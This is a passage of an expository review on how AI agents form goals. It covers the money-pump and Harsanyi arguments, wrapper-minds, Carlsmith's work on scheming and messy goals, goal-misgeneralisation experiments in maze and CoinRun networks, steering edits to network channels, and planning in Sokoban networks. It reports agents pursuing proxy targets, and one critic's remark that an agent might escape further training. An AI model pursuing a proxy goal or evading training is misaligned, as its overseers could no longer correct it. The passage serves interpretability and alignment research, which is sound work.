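| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A few times, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and either of them can refuse. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would be better off if they made both changes. Before the offers begin, they can therefore agree that each will give up one veto.

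The terms of the deal have to reflect how often each kind of offer comes up. Suppose John's concession would turn mushroom into anchovy 10% of the time, while David's would turn anchovy into pepperoni 20% of the time. If both always conceded, John would gain 0.3 on average and David would gain nothing. If a coin toss when they sign the deal decides whether David has to concede, each gains 0.1 on average. They then get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before.

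Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with such a gap has an incentive to close it. They also argue that preferences without such gaps fit a utility function, so they expect the committee to keep making deals until it acts like a single maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as intuitive, not fully rigorous, and list several problems with it. John and David might disagree about which offers are coming, in which case there may be no terms they both like. John and David also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd. Wentworth and Lorell reply that something else could do the planning, such as a designer, evolution, or a network's training procedure.

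Thornley was not persuaded, because the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to veto every change that makes some member worse off. If John and David expect to be offered pepperoni later, they can accept anchovy first without deciding how anchovy ranks in general. This seems right when they know which offers are coming, but otherwise they need some policy for taking risks on each other's behalf, and a contract is one way to set it.

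### What a merged goal would look like

If the members do merge their preferences, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 describes the result. It assumes that each member's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. It also assumes that the group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too. Under these assumptions, the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

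group utility = weight 1 × utility 1 + weight 2 × utility 2 + …

Roughly, the reason is that the group has to rank two lotteries equally if they have the same expected utility for every member, so its ranking can depend only on the members' utilities. When we mix two lotteries, each member's expected utility is an average of their expected utilities from the two, and the group's has to be an average with the same weights. A weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices, is the only formula that works this way for every mixture.

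The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, John and David rank the toppings by the last column of the table, which gives the same order as their contract. The order stays the same for any weight for David between one third and two thirds, with the rest going to John. If David's weight is higher, anchovy moves above pepperoni, and if it is lower, mushroom moves above anchovy.

Harsanyi's theorem can't show that an agent's goals must merge, because it assumes that the group already has a complete ranking, which the committee with vetoes lacks. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to simple shards, which may have no utility functions to add up. Even where it does apply, goals can merge without any being removed, as in Turner's values handshake.

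### Which losses training penalises

Philosophers normally use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an agent to have certain preferences. Thornley notes that writers on AI safety instead conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have those preferences. Whether that prediction is correct depends on how the systems are produced.

Reinforcement learning penalises a loss only if it happens during training and lowers the reward. Suppose an agent makes the child's two swaps for no gain and loses 0.2 in reward on each round trip. If the offers come up in every episode, the reward provides a clear signal against the swaps. If they come up in one episode in a thousand, the average loss is only 0.0002 per episode. If they never come up, the reward provides no signal against the swaps.

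The formula from Elliott and colleagues illustrates how much the frequency of the offers matters. Suppose the consistent policy is more complex by 100 on their measure. Their idealised learner would switch to it after about 4,200 episodes if every episode contained the offers, but only after about 7.9 million if one in a thousand did. However, a consistent policy might be the simpler one.

Reward also measures success by the designers' standards, not the agent's. If an agent has learned to like red boxes and keeps trading them away at a loss, its reward falls only if the boxes affect its score. Training can even reinforce preferences that change with context. If the designers gave the child's 1.4 and 1.0 as rewards, they would be training her to keep swapping. *Why Subagents?* makes a similar point about evolution and market competition, which don't usually penalise an agent just because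 its preferences depend on its past.

An agent could also remove the conflicts between its goals itself, as Turner's robot does, but only if it understood its own preferences and could change them. Until then, whether its goals merge depends mostly on its training, apart from any merging its designers build in. Researchers have measured how consistent the choices of trained language models are, but we couldn't have predicted their findings from the money-pump argument.

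### Whether one fixed goal must control the rest

Even perfectly consistent preferences might change over time. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why people expected AGIs, AI systems with general abilities like a human's, to have goals that never change. On that view, an AGI has a single final goal that determines which abilities it uses and when, and nothing it learns can alter that goal. People now call such a system a *wrapper-mind*, because the goal works like a wrapper around everything else in its mind.

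Nostalgebraist points out that a system's capability doesn't come from its wrapper, the fixed goal that directs everything else it does. A system that wants paperclips and plays excellent chess wins because of its chess-playing routines, and wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose a move. Humans became much more capable than other apes without a wrapper. We can plan across many areas of life, but our goals change, and we often welcome the change. A system with a fixed goal would try to protect that goal, but this doesn't explain why the system would have a fixed goal in the first place.

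The question matters because an AI system without a wrapper might be unsure what is right, and people might be able to change its mind. One respondent to nostalgebraist's question said that learning systems hold something more like a spread of possible goals, which depends on the situation and shifts as they meet new situations. The respondent agreed that moral uncertainty was likely but doubted that people could persuade a system much smarter than they are.

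*In defense of wrapper minds* (Ruthenis, 2022) argues that training in sufficiently varied environments pushes systems toward becoming wrapper-minds, though not that every intelligent system becomes one. In such an environment, as in Ruthenis's story about platform games, the agent can't rely on stored heuristics alone and has to invent new ones. Training will therefore build a heuristic-generator, and Ruthenis argued that it will be aimed at the training goal, because heuristics aimed elsewhere would waste effort and reduce reward. The generator would also need the power to suppress or rewrite older heuristics when they stopped working, which would make it, in effect, a wrapper around the rest of the agent.

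One critic objected that Ruthenis was combining two claims, one about how an agent's mind is organised and one about what it wants. A smart enough agent could have a single fixed goal that was only correlated with reward and still score just as well in training. More varied training might teach it exactly what the trainers were rewarding without making it want that. Ruthenis replied that he expected the goal to be a proxy, but one that got closer to the training goal as training became more varied.

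The critic also asked why the generator had to control the agent. The agent's shards could use it in an unfamiliar place, store the new heuristics it produced, and then carry on as before. The critic added that by the time an agent had such general machinery, it might also be able to escape further training. Ruthenis thought training would have more time to shape the generator than the critic suggested, and compared this with the long period people spent as hunter-gatherers while evolution was still shaping them.

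Ruthenis makes a good case that varied environments favour a general ability to work out new behaviour. But this ability could serve several goals in turn, as human planning does, so his argument doesn't show that one goal must control it. Another commenter suggested that this ability might work out how to win at Go when the agent is playing it, without representing the reward function.

### Clean and messy goals

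Both sides of this debate tend to talk as though an agent's goals were separate from its abilities. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this *clean goal-directedness*. The agent has something like a slot that holds its goal, and it uses general knowledge and reasoning to pursue whatever goal is in the slot. In *messy goal-directedness*, the agent pursues goals through a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and skills.

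Carlsmith admits he isn't fully clear about the distinction and treats it as a matter of degree, with humans in the middle. We can reason about how to do a task we have never tried, but we also sometimes reach into a cookie jar without deciding to. He expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, as Ruthenis does, but thinks that pressure to act quickly in a narrower range of situations favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts could fail in cryptocurrency markets. Every real agent has limited resources and experience, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain messy to some extent.

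He illustrates one consequence with two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him handle the animals less roughly. If an AI system's goals and abilities are mixed together like Bob's, it may perform worse when it does a task only as a means to something else.

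Messiness also affects how training can change a goal. If a network stores its goal separately from its abilities, a small change to its parameters could redirect all those abilities at once. In a messy network, training would have to alter many heuristics and habits of attention, and the early changes might not improve its score. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes messy systems safe, since humans are messy and some seek power. But he suspects that researchers have relied too heavily on the model of an expected utility maximiser, and that this may be one of the main ways discussion of alignment has gone wrong.

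## Maze-solving networks that pursue more than one target

Experiments can help determine whether an agent has something like a slot for its goal, as in Carlsmith's clean case. Small networks that play video games are convenient subjects because researchers can run them in thousands of new levels, and can read and change the numbers they compute. Some of these networks head for more than one target, and a very small edit can send them to a new one. But it isn't obvious that the researchers edited a goal.

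### Skilful pursuit of the wrong target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They trained networks on Procgen, a set of simple games with randomly generated levels, so an agent has to learn general skills. In one game, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

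In one maze game, a mouse looks for cheese. In the main version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse still found its way to the corner and ignored the cheese.

Two further experiments tested preferences for colour and shape rather than location. In the first, a network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference for colour in a simplified version with small mazes and no dead ends. The paper also notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is weak evidence of a goal.

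In the other experiment, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. In the test there were two keys for every chest, so the extra keys were useless, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The network had learned to treat keys as an end even though the reward was correct, whereas Marklund and colleagues' example of treating a means as an end began with a mistake in the reward.

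Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation depends only on behaviour. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device with no goal, and it still earns little of the intended reward. A set of rules such as "go up and right where possible" might meet this definition. Several targets can also fit the same path. The CoinRun agent, for instance, might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, though further tests suggested it had learned to move right.

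### How much variety removes a proxy

A little variety in training can be enough to remove the CoinRun proxy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. The maze proxy was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the corner, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

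Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a mathematical account of when a proxy can survive. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the very best policy, so if it can stop within 0.01 of the best average score, it can stop at this one. In general, the proxy can survive if

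share of training mazes that separate the two goals ≤ shortfall at which training may stop

If 90% of later mazes separate the goals, and the same mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those by going to the corner, it will lose more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows only that training can end this way. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily, which may be why placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels changed the agent's behaviour so much in CoinRun.

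Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to choose training mazes by *regret*, the gap between the policy's score in a maze and the best possible score there. An adversary that looks for high regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. They prove that a policy within a given distance of the best by this standard will be within the same distance of the best score in any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The remedy also works only if trainers can generate the unusual mazes and reward the right thing in them.

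### A mouse that has to choose

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied the internal workings of one of Langosco's maze networks. As far as they knew, nobody had located a goal inside a trained policy network before. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so it chooses each move from a single picture of the whole maze. In training, the mouse always started at the bottom left, and the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

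The researchers ran the network in 10,000 random mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the training block and the route to it split off from the route to the corner, so the mouse had to choose between them. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In the rest it often headed for the corner, though in some it reached neither.

Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The researchers also left each distance out of the model in turn.

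| Information used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the walking distance from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the corner clearly matters most. The other two distances are closely related to each other, so the model does almost as well with only one of them.

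Mini and colleagues also checked networks trained with other block sizes. Those trained with a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 block never pursued cheese outside the top-right region. For all thirteen block sizes from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, walking distance and distance from the corner had the same effect as before. Straight-line distance from the fork had the same effect for nine of these sizes, no effect for three and the opposite effect for one.

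A mouse that goes to the corner earns full reward when the cheese is always in the corner square, but will often miss the cheese when it can be anywhere in the 5-by-5 block. Turner argued that if training on the larger block selected above all for goals that maximise reward, it should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. A reader replied that hardly anyone holds such a strict view of selection, because it would mean that training nearly always produces a policy that has memorised its training data.

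The network reached the cheese reliably in training. Heading for the corner and then for any nearby cheese works well there, though neither would be enough alone. The result is therefore evidence against expecting training to produce one simple goal that fits the reward, but it doesn't show that the learned policy earned little reward.

### What people predicted

Before publishing the results, Turner described the network's training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to predict the findings. One question was whether the network would have a single objective that it planned over, several goals active in different contexts, or something weirder. Four readers gave probabilities for the single objective: 80%, 10%, 10% and 0.5%. The reader who gave 0.5% put 99% on something weirder.

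Turner promised to post the team's own answers later. The project's first write-up, the online post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, mentions some of the team's expectations. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after accounting for walking distance. For an agent that simply tried to get cheese quickly, only the number of steps would matter. But if the sight of nearby cheese activated a cheese shard, how close the cheese looked should matter too. The main analysis supported this prediction, though the effect was small and less consistent across networks than the other two.

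The team also expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was near the corner, because it had earned its rewards there. Their first analysis showed the opposite, but they later concluded that this result was probably a statistical artefact. They had also expected the mouse to have one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first treated mazes where it did something else as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were richer than these two.

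The successful prediction can also be reached without shard theory. One of Turner's readers expected straight-line distance to matter because the network is convolutional. Such a network processes an image in small neighbouring patches, so information about the cheese spreads only a short way at each layer. This reader had already talked to the team about the results, which may have influenced the answer, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the mouse may ignore distant cheese because the network can't easily connect the cheese with the fork, rather than because a cheese shard is inactive.

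Shard theory predicts that cheese should attract the mouse most near the corner where the mouse found it in training. But almost any network tends to perform best in situations like those it was trained on. One reader who thought the mouse would have learned a simple habit of going up and right also gave a 90% chance that cheese would be most attractive near the corner.

### Several goals, or one rule with distance in it

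Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. But an agent with fixed preferences can also make different choices in different mazes. Suppose the corner is worth 10 to the mouse, the cheese is worth 8, and each step needed to reach a target reduces its value by 10%. From a fork 12 steps from the corner, going there is worth 10 × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.8. Cheese 9 steps away is worth 8 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.1, so the mouse chooses the cheese. Cheese 10 steps away is worth slightly less than the corner, so the mouse chooses the corner.

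Chance could also make walking distance look important, because the mouse picks each move at random according to the network's probabilities. If it has a 95% chance of making the right move at each step, it will walk 5 steps without a mistake 77% of the time but 15 steps only 46% of the time. It would then reach distant cheese less often even if it had no other target. Mini and colleagues partly answer this by looking at the probabilities at the fork. In a pair of mazes that differ in walking distance but not in the two straight-line distances, the network is much less likely to turn towards the cheese when the walk is longer.

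The simple rule of discounted values explains the effect of straight-line distance less well, because it counts only steps. Two mazes in the online write-up are also hard to reconcile with the rule. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in the other it won't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. Under the rule, the shorter detour should be more attractive, unless the second fork is much closer to the corner than the first.

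A single rule could still fit the behaviour if it valued cheese more when the cheese was near the corner. But with enough distinctions of this kind, one rule could fit any behaviour, as with Wentworth's split outcomes. The behavioural evidence therefore rules out some simple single goals but does not establish that there are several.

The behaviour might also disappear in a better-trained agent. One critic thought a small improvement to the training could produce a mouse that simply finds the cheese, and offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time after training on the same task. Turner disagreed that many slight changes would have this effect, though he thought some particular changes might.

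### Channels that track the cheese

Evidence from inside the network could help, because researchers can test whether different parts of it handle different targets. About halfway through, the network's activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, 32,768 in all. Each grid, called a *channel*, works like a rough map of the picture. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose high values followed it.

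The researchers tested whether the network uses these eleven channels by replacing their values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change the mouse's choice. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information too.

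Another measure gave a weaker result. Replacing the channels changed the mouse's move probabilities by an average of 0.88% across every square of 30 mazes when the cheese was in the same place, and by 1.26% when it wasn't. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The difference for the cheese channels was a little smaller than Turner had expected, but he pointed out that an average over the whole maze can hide a large change at a few important squares.

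The researchers then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single number in channel 55 to a large positive value, at the point on the channel's map that corresponded to a chosen square. Although this changed only one of the 32,768 activations, the mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the probability that the mouse would walk directly to the chosen square and converted it into an average probability per step. With the cheese removed, the average over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Because these figures are per step, a mouse would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and about 2.6% of the time at 0.695, though it might still reach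 the square after some wandering.

Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Steering was harder the further the square was from the usual route to the corner. One member of the team guessed that in the largest mazes they could get the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. So the network partly passes the retargeting test. It can reuse its maze-solving ability to reach a new place, but its tendency to go up and right limits where it can be sent.

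### Whether the channels hold a goal or a belief

The online write-up describes channel 55 as part of the circuits that motivate the mouse to seek cheese. A reader asked why the channel wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is. Changing a belief can change behaviour without changing the goal, just as someone convinced that the bakery has moved will walk to a different street but still want bread.

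In a simple system, behaviour may not show whether the target or the measurement has changed. Turning a thermostat's dial up by 5 degrees makes the room warmer. Fitting a sensor that reads 5 degrees too low has the same effect, because the heating responds only to the difference between the target set on the dial and the temperature the sensor reports.

Another of Mini and colleagues' edits looks more like a change in what the network perceives. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted it throughout the maze, the mouse usually ignored the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did not change how often the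 mouse chose the cheese.

Adding the vector did not strengthen the mouse's attraction to cheese, and the vector's effect depended heavily on where the cheese was. Neither result is what one would expect if the vector controlled how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese. Both make more sense if subtracting the vector hides whatever is at a particular place and adding it duplicates information the network already has about visible cheese. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour in a few mazes.

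The researchers also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse avoid the corner. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate. But a mouse with a single rule could also show both effects if the vectors change what the network perceives.

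Grietzer gave one reason to see the channels as more than beliefs. Several represent the cheese's location but seem to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, whereas channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze. On this view, each channel feeds its own small cheese-seeking computation, similar to a subshard.

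Turner replied more generally that any motivation must consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, so each part, examined closely, will look like a mere record of where something is. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the whole mechanism that draws the mouse to a location and normally sets that location to where the cheese is. On this definition, changing where the network registers the cheese is one way of changing the motivation.

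The reader accepted that motivations must have simpler parts but thought the difference would matter for more intelligent agents. The mouse does only one thing with the cheese's location, so changing the location has a predictable effect. An agent that makes complicated plans might use the same belief in many ways, so editing that belief would not reliably produce the intended behaviour. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are built than in controlling advanced systems this way.

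An experiment could separate the two interpretations by rewarding the mouse for reaching cheese in mazes with blue walls and for avoiding it in mazes with red walls, so that the mouse would use the same information in two ways. If an edit to channel 55 attracted the mouse in the blue mazes and repelled it in the red ones, the channel would represent a belief about the cheese. If the edit attracted the mouse in both, the channel would be closer to a target.

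### An agent that collects keys in order

The mouse's maze contained only one object, the cheese. A master's student at the University of Cape Town later studied a network that had to pursue several objects in the Procgen game Heist. The agent collects blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a smaller network than the mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, until it almost always succeeded.

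The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent no longer needed keys and could have gone straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. As with the chests, a means of getting reward had become a target in its own right. However, the agent's preferences seem quite orderly. A fixed rule of collecting the next object in the usual sequence would produce the same behaviour, so the agent may not have a separate, competing goal for each of the four objects.

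The internal evidence was less like what Mini and colleagues had found. The student put each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network's activations as the agent approached. In the later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects with almost the same pattern over time, but the strength of the response depended on the object.

If the level determines which object the network pursues, changing it should change the target. The student tested this by adding the same number to every activation in one layer.

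| Number added | Key the agent took | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red | 52% |

The agent could still navigate the maze after these changes. Shifts in the other convolutional layers also redirected it, and a shift in the first layer sent it to the gem in half the runs.

The student traced the effect to strongly negative values that covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the values around that spot rose to nearly zero. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore made it resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key would already be gone. In another test, the student set the values in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth, whichever objects the zeroed arms contained. This edit therefore acted on places rather than on particular keys.

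These results conflict with the idea that each goal has its own set of channels. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard doesn't strictly require separate channels, but shared channels would make it harder to answer Chan's complaint that there is no procedure for finding shards. The results may also conflict less with the cheese channels than they seem to, because with only one object in the maze, nobody could tell whether those channels tracked cheese in particular or any object worth reaching.

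The evidence comes from one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in its training. The student couldn't predict which shifts led to which key, and had no firm explanation for why a negative shift led to the red key. Some of the other edits used values far outside the network's normal range, so they may have worked through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Setting values to zero, which is within that range, avoids this problem.

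Even then, it is unclear whether the values represent a belief or a motivation. A key disappears from the picture when the agent collects it, so the rise in the values around it could equally represent that nothing is there or that the agent no longer has any reason to go there.

### Targets without search

Neither the mouse nor the key collector has been shown to search. In both cases an edit changes where the agent goes, but a rule such as "move along the route to the marked place" would explain this. Finding the route takes some computation, but the network need not compare routes. In a maze without loops, it could repeatedly fill in dead ends until only the direct route was left. One of Turner's readers suggested a similar process, in which information about which squares connect spreads outwards from the mouse and the cheese, layer by layer. That would explain why the mouse does better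 when the cheese is close.

A network that plays Sokoban provides better evidence of internal plans. However, *Searching for Goals* notes that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible, so researchers can't easily combine tests for plans with retargeting tests.

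## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Unlike the mazes, the puzzle game Sokoban is hard to win without thinking ahead. Researchers have decoded and changed the plans of Sokoban-playing networks, and worked out much of the procedure that produces those plans. The networks learned this procedure through reinforcement learning, without anyone building it in.

### The game and the network

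In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes until every box stands on a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull one. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target when that blocks the only corridor to another box. A player who always takes the next rewarding step will therefore make many levels unsolvable.

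Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on up to 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. They used a policy gradient method with a value function. A network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target, and a small amount for every step.

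Guez and colleagues gave their networks neither a model of their surroundings nor a search procedure written by a programmer, though programs that plan usually have both. The network that did best across their tests has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in a row. Researchers call one run through the three layers a *tick*. Each layer also has a memory, which carries over to the next tick and the next move. This memory consists of 32 channels, each of which works like a rough map of the board, as in the maze network.

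After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A rival design that uses a model to simulate future moves solved 84%. The network also worked on levels with more boxes than those it was trained on, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes.

The most suggestive evidence of planning came from a test in which Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This provided more computation but no new information, and the network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra computation would have no obvious benefit for a fixed set of reflexes.

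Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They questioned whether a network's inner workings should disqualify it as a planner if it imitated one almost perfectly. But as with the stored table of chess endgames, behaviour alone can't show whether a network forms plans or relies on a great many rules.

### Plans that researchers can read and change

To settle this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does.

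For the first condition, they used *linear probes*, simple statistical models that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. A second predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet both did far better than probes given the picture of the board instead. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a map of arrows that usually made connected routes between boxes and targets.

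The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mostly examples. In some levels, the decoded plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one elsewhere a few ticks later. In others, the researchers added a wall across the planned route after the first step, and the plan changed to go round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three of the five examples they show and stayed the same in the other two.

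A test with corridors gives firmer support. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at its entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target would block the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps of thinking to do as well when it was 14 squares long. The decoded plans may explain the difference. The planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and until it reached the entrance, the agent planned to push the nearby box straight onto the nearby target.

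For the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short option. The researchers then changed the network's activations so that they represented squares on the short option as ones the agent or box would never use, and the start of the long option as part of the plan. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long option. For comparison, the researchers also made edits of similar size in random directions.

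| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers repeated the edit to the short option at every step, and the method worked less well without this part. So the edit did not simply install a new plan that the agent then carried out. But other edits, which marked the right first moves in the agent's plan, allowed it to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The researchers tested these edits on 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra thinking time. A crude disturbance of the network would be unlikely to help the agent in this way.

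### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own version of the network and found that it sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. They argue that it has learned to delay while its plan is unfinished, even though each step in their version of the game reduces its reward by 0.1.

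Several results support this. The agent's plans were worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other levels, and they improved about 60% faster while it was circling. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that were penalised less for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still instead of taking many of their circling steps, which suggests that the movement itself had no purpose.

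Wasting six steps reduces the reward by 0.6, while finishing a level adds 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by only 6 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because the network keeps losing reward on a failed level until time runs out. The network seems to have something like the context-dependent gate in the earlier toy example, except that this gate switches between acting now and planning for longer.

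The network also plans far ahead. A probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. But Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They looked for a value that the network assigned to each plan and could not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network used heuristics to improve a single plan rather than searching.

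### How the network builds a plan

The same group later traced the planning procedure through the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that individual channels hold the plan directly, so they no longer needed probes. A high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down next. Other channels do the same for the other directions and for the agent's own movements. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, the researchers classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold parts of the plan.

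A simplified example on a small board shows how the procedure works. There is open floor around the part shown, so the agent can get behind the box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box | Floor | Wall |
| Row 2 | Floor | Floor | Floor |
| Row 3 | Floor | Floor | Target |

The network begins by marking possible moves from the box's square, putting positive values in the "down" and "right" channels there. It also marks the last push of any route to the target, which is either "right" from the square on the target's left or "down" from the square above it.

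The network then extends these marks into paths using *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how the value at one square affects its neighbours at the next stage of computation. One kernel extends the "down" path forwards from the box, from row 1 to row 2, and another extends the "right" path backwards from the target, from column 2 to column 1 along the bottom row. The two paths meet in the bottom left corner of the table and form a complete route of down, down, right, right. Other kernels pass values from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn. Their weights are smaller, which biases the network towards straight paths.

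The path that goes right from the box runs into the wall, where the "right" channel has a negative value. The same kernels that build paths by carrying positive values back from a target also remove them by carrying negative values back from a wall. Here the negative value lowers "right" first at column 2 and then at the box, so the dead end disappears from the plan.

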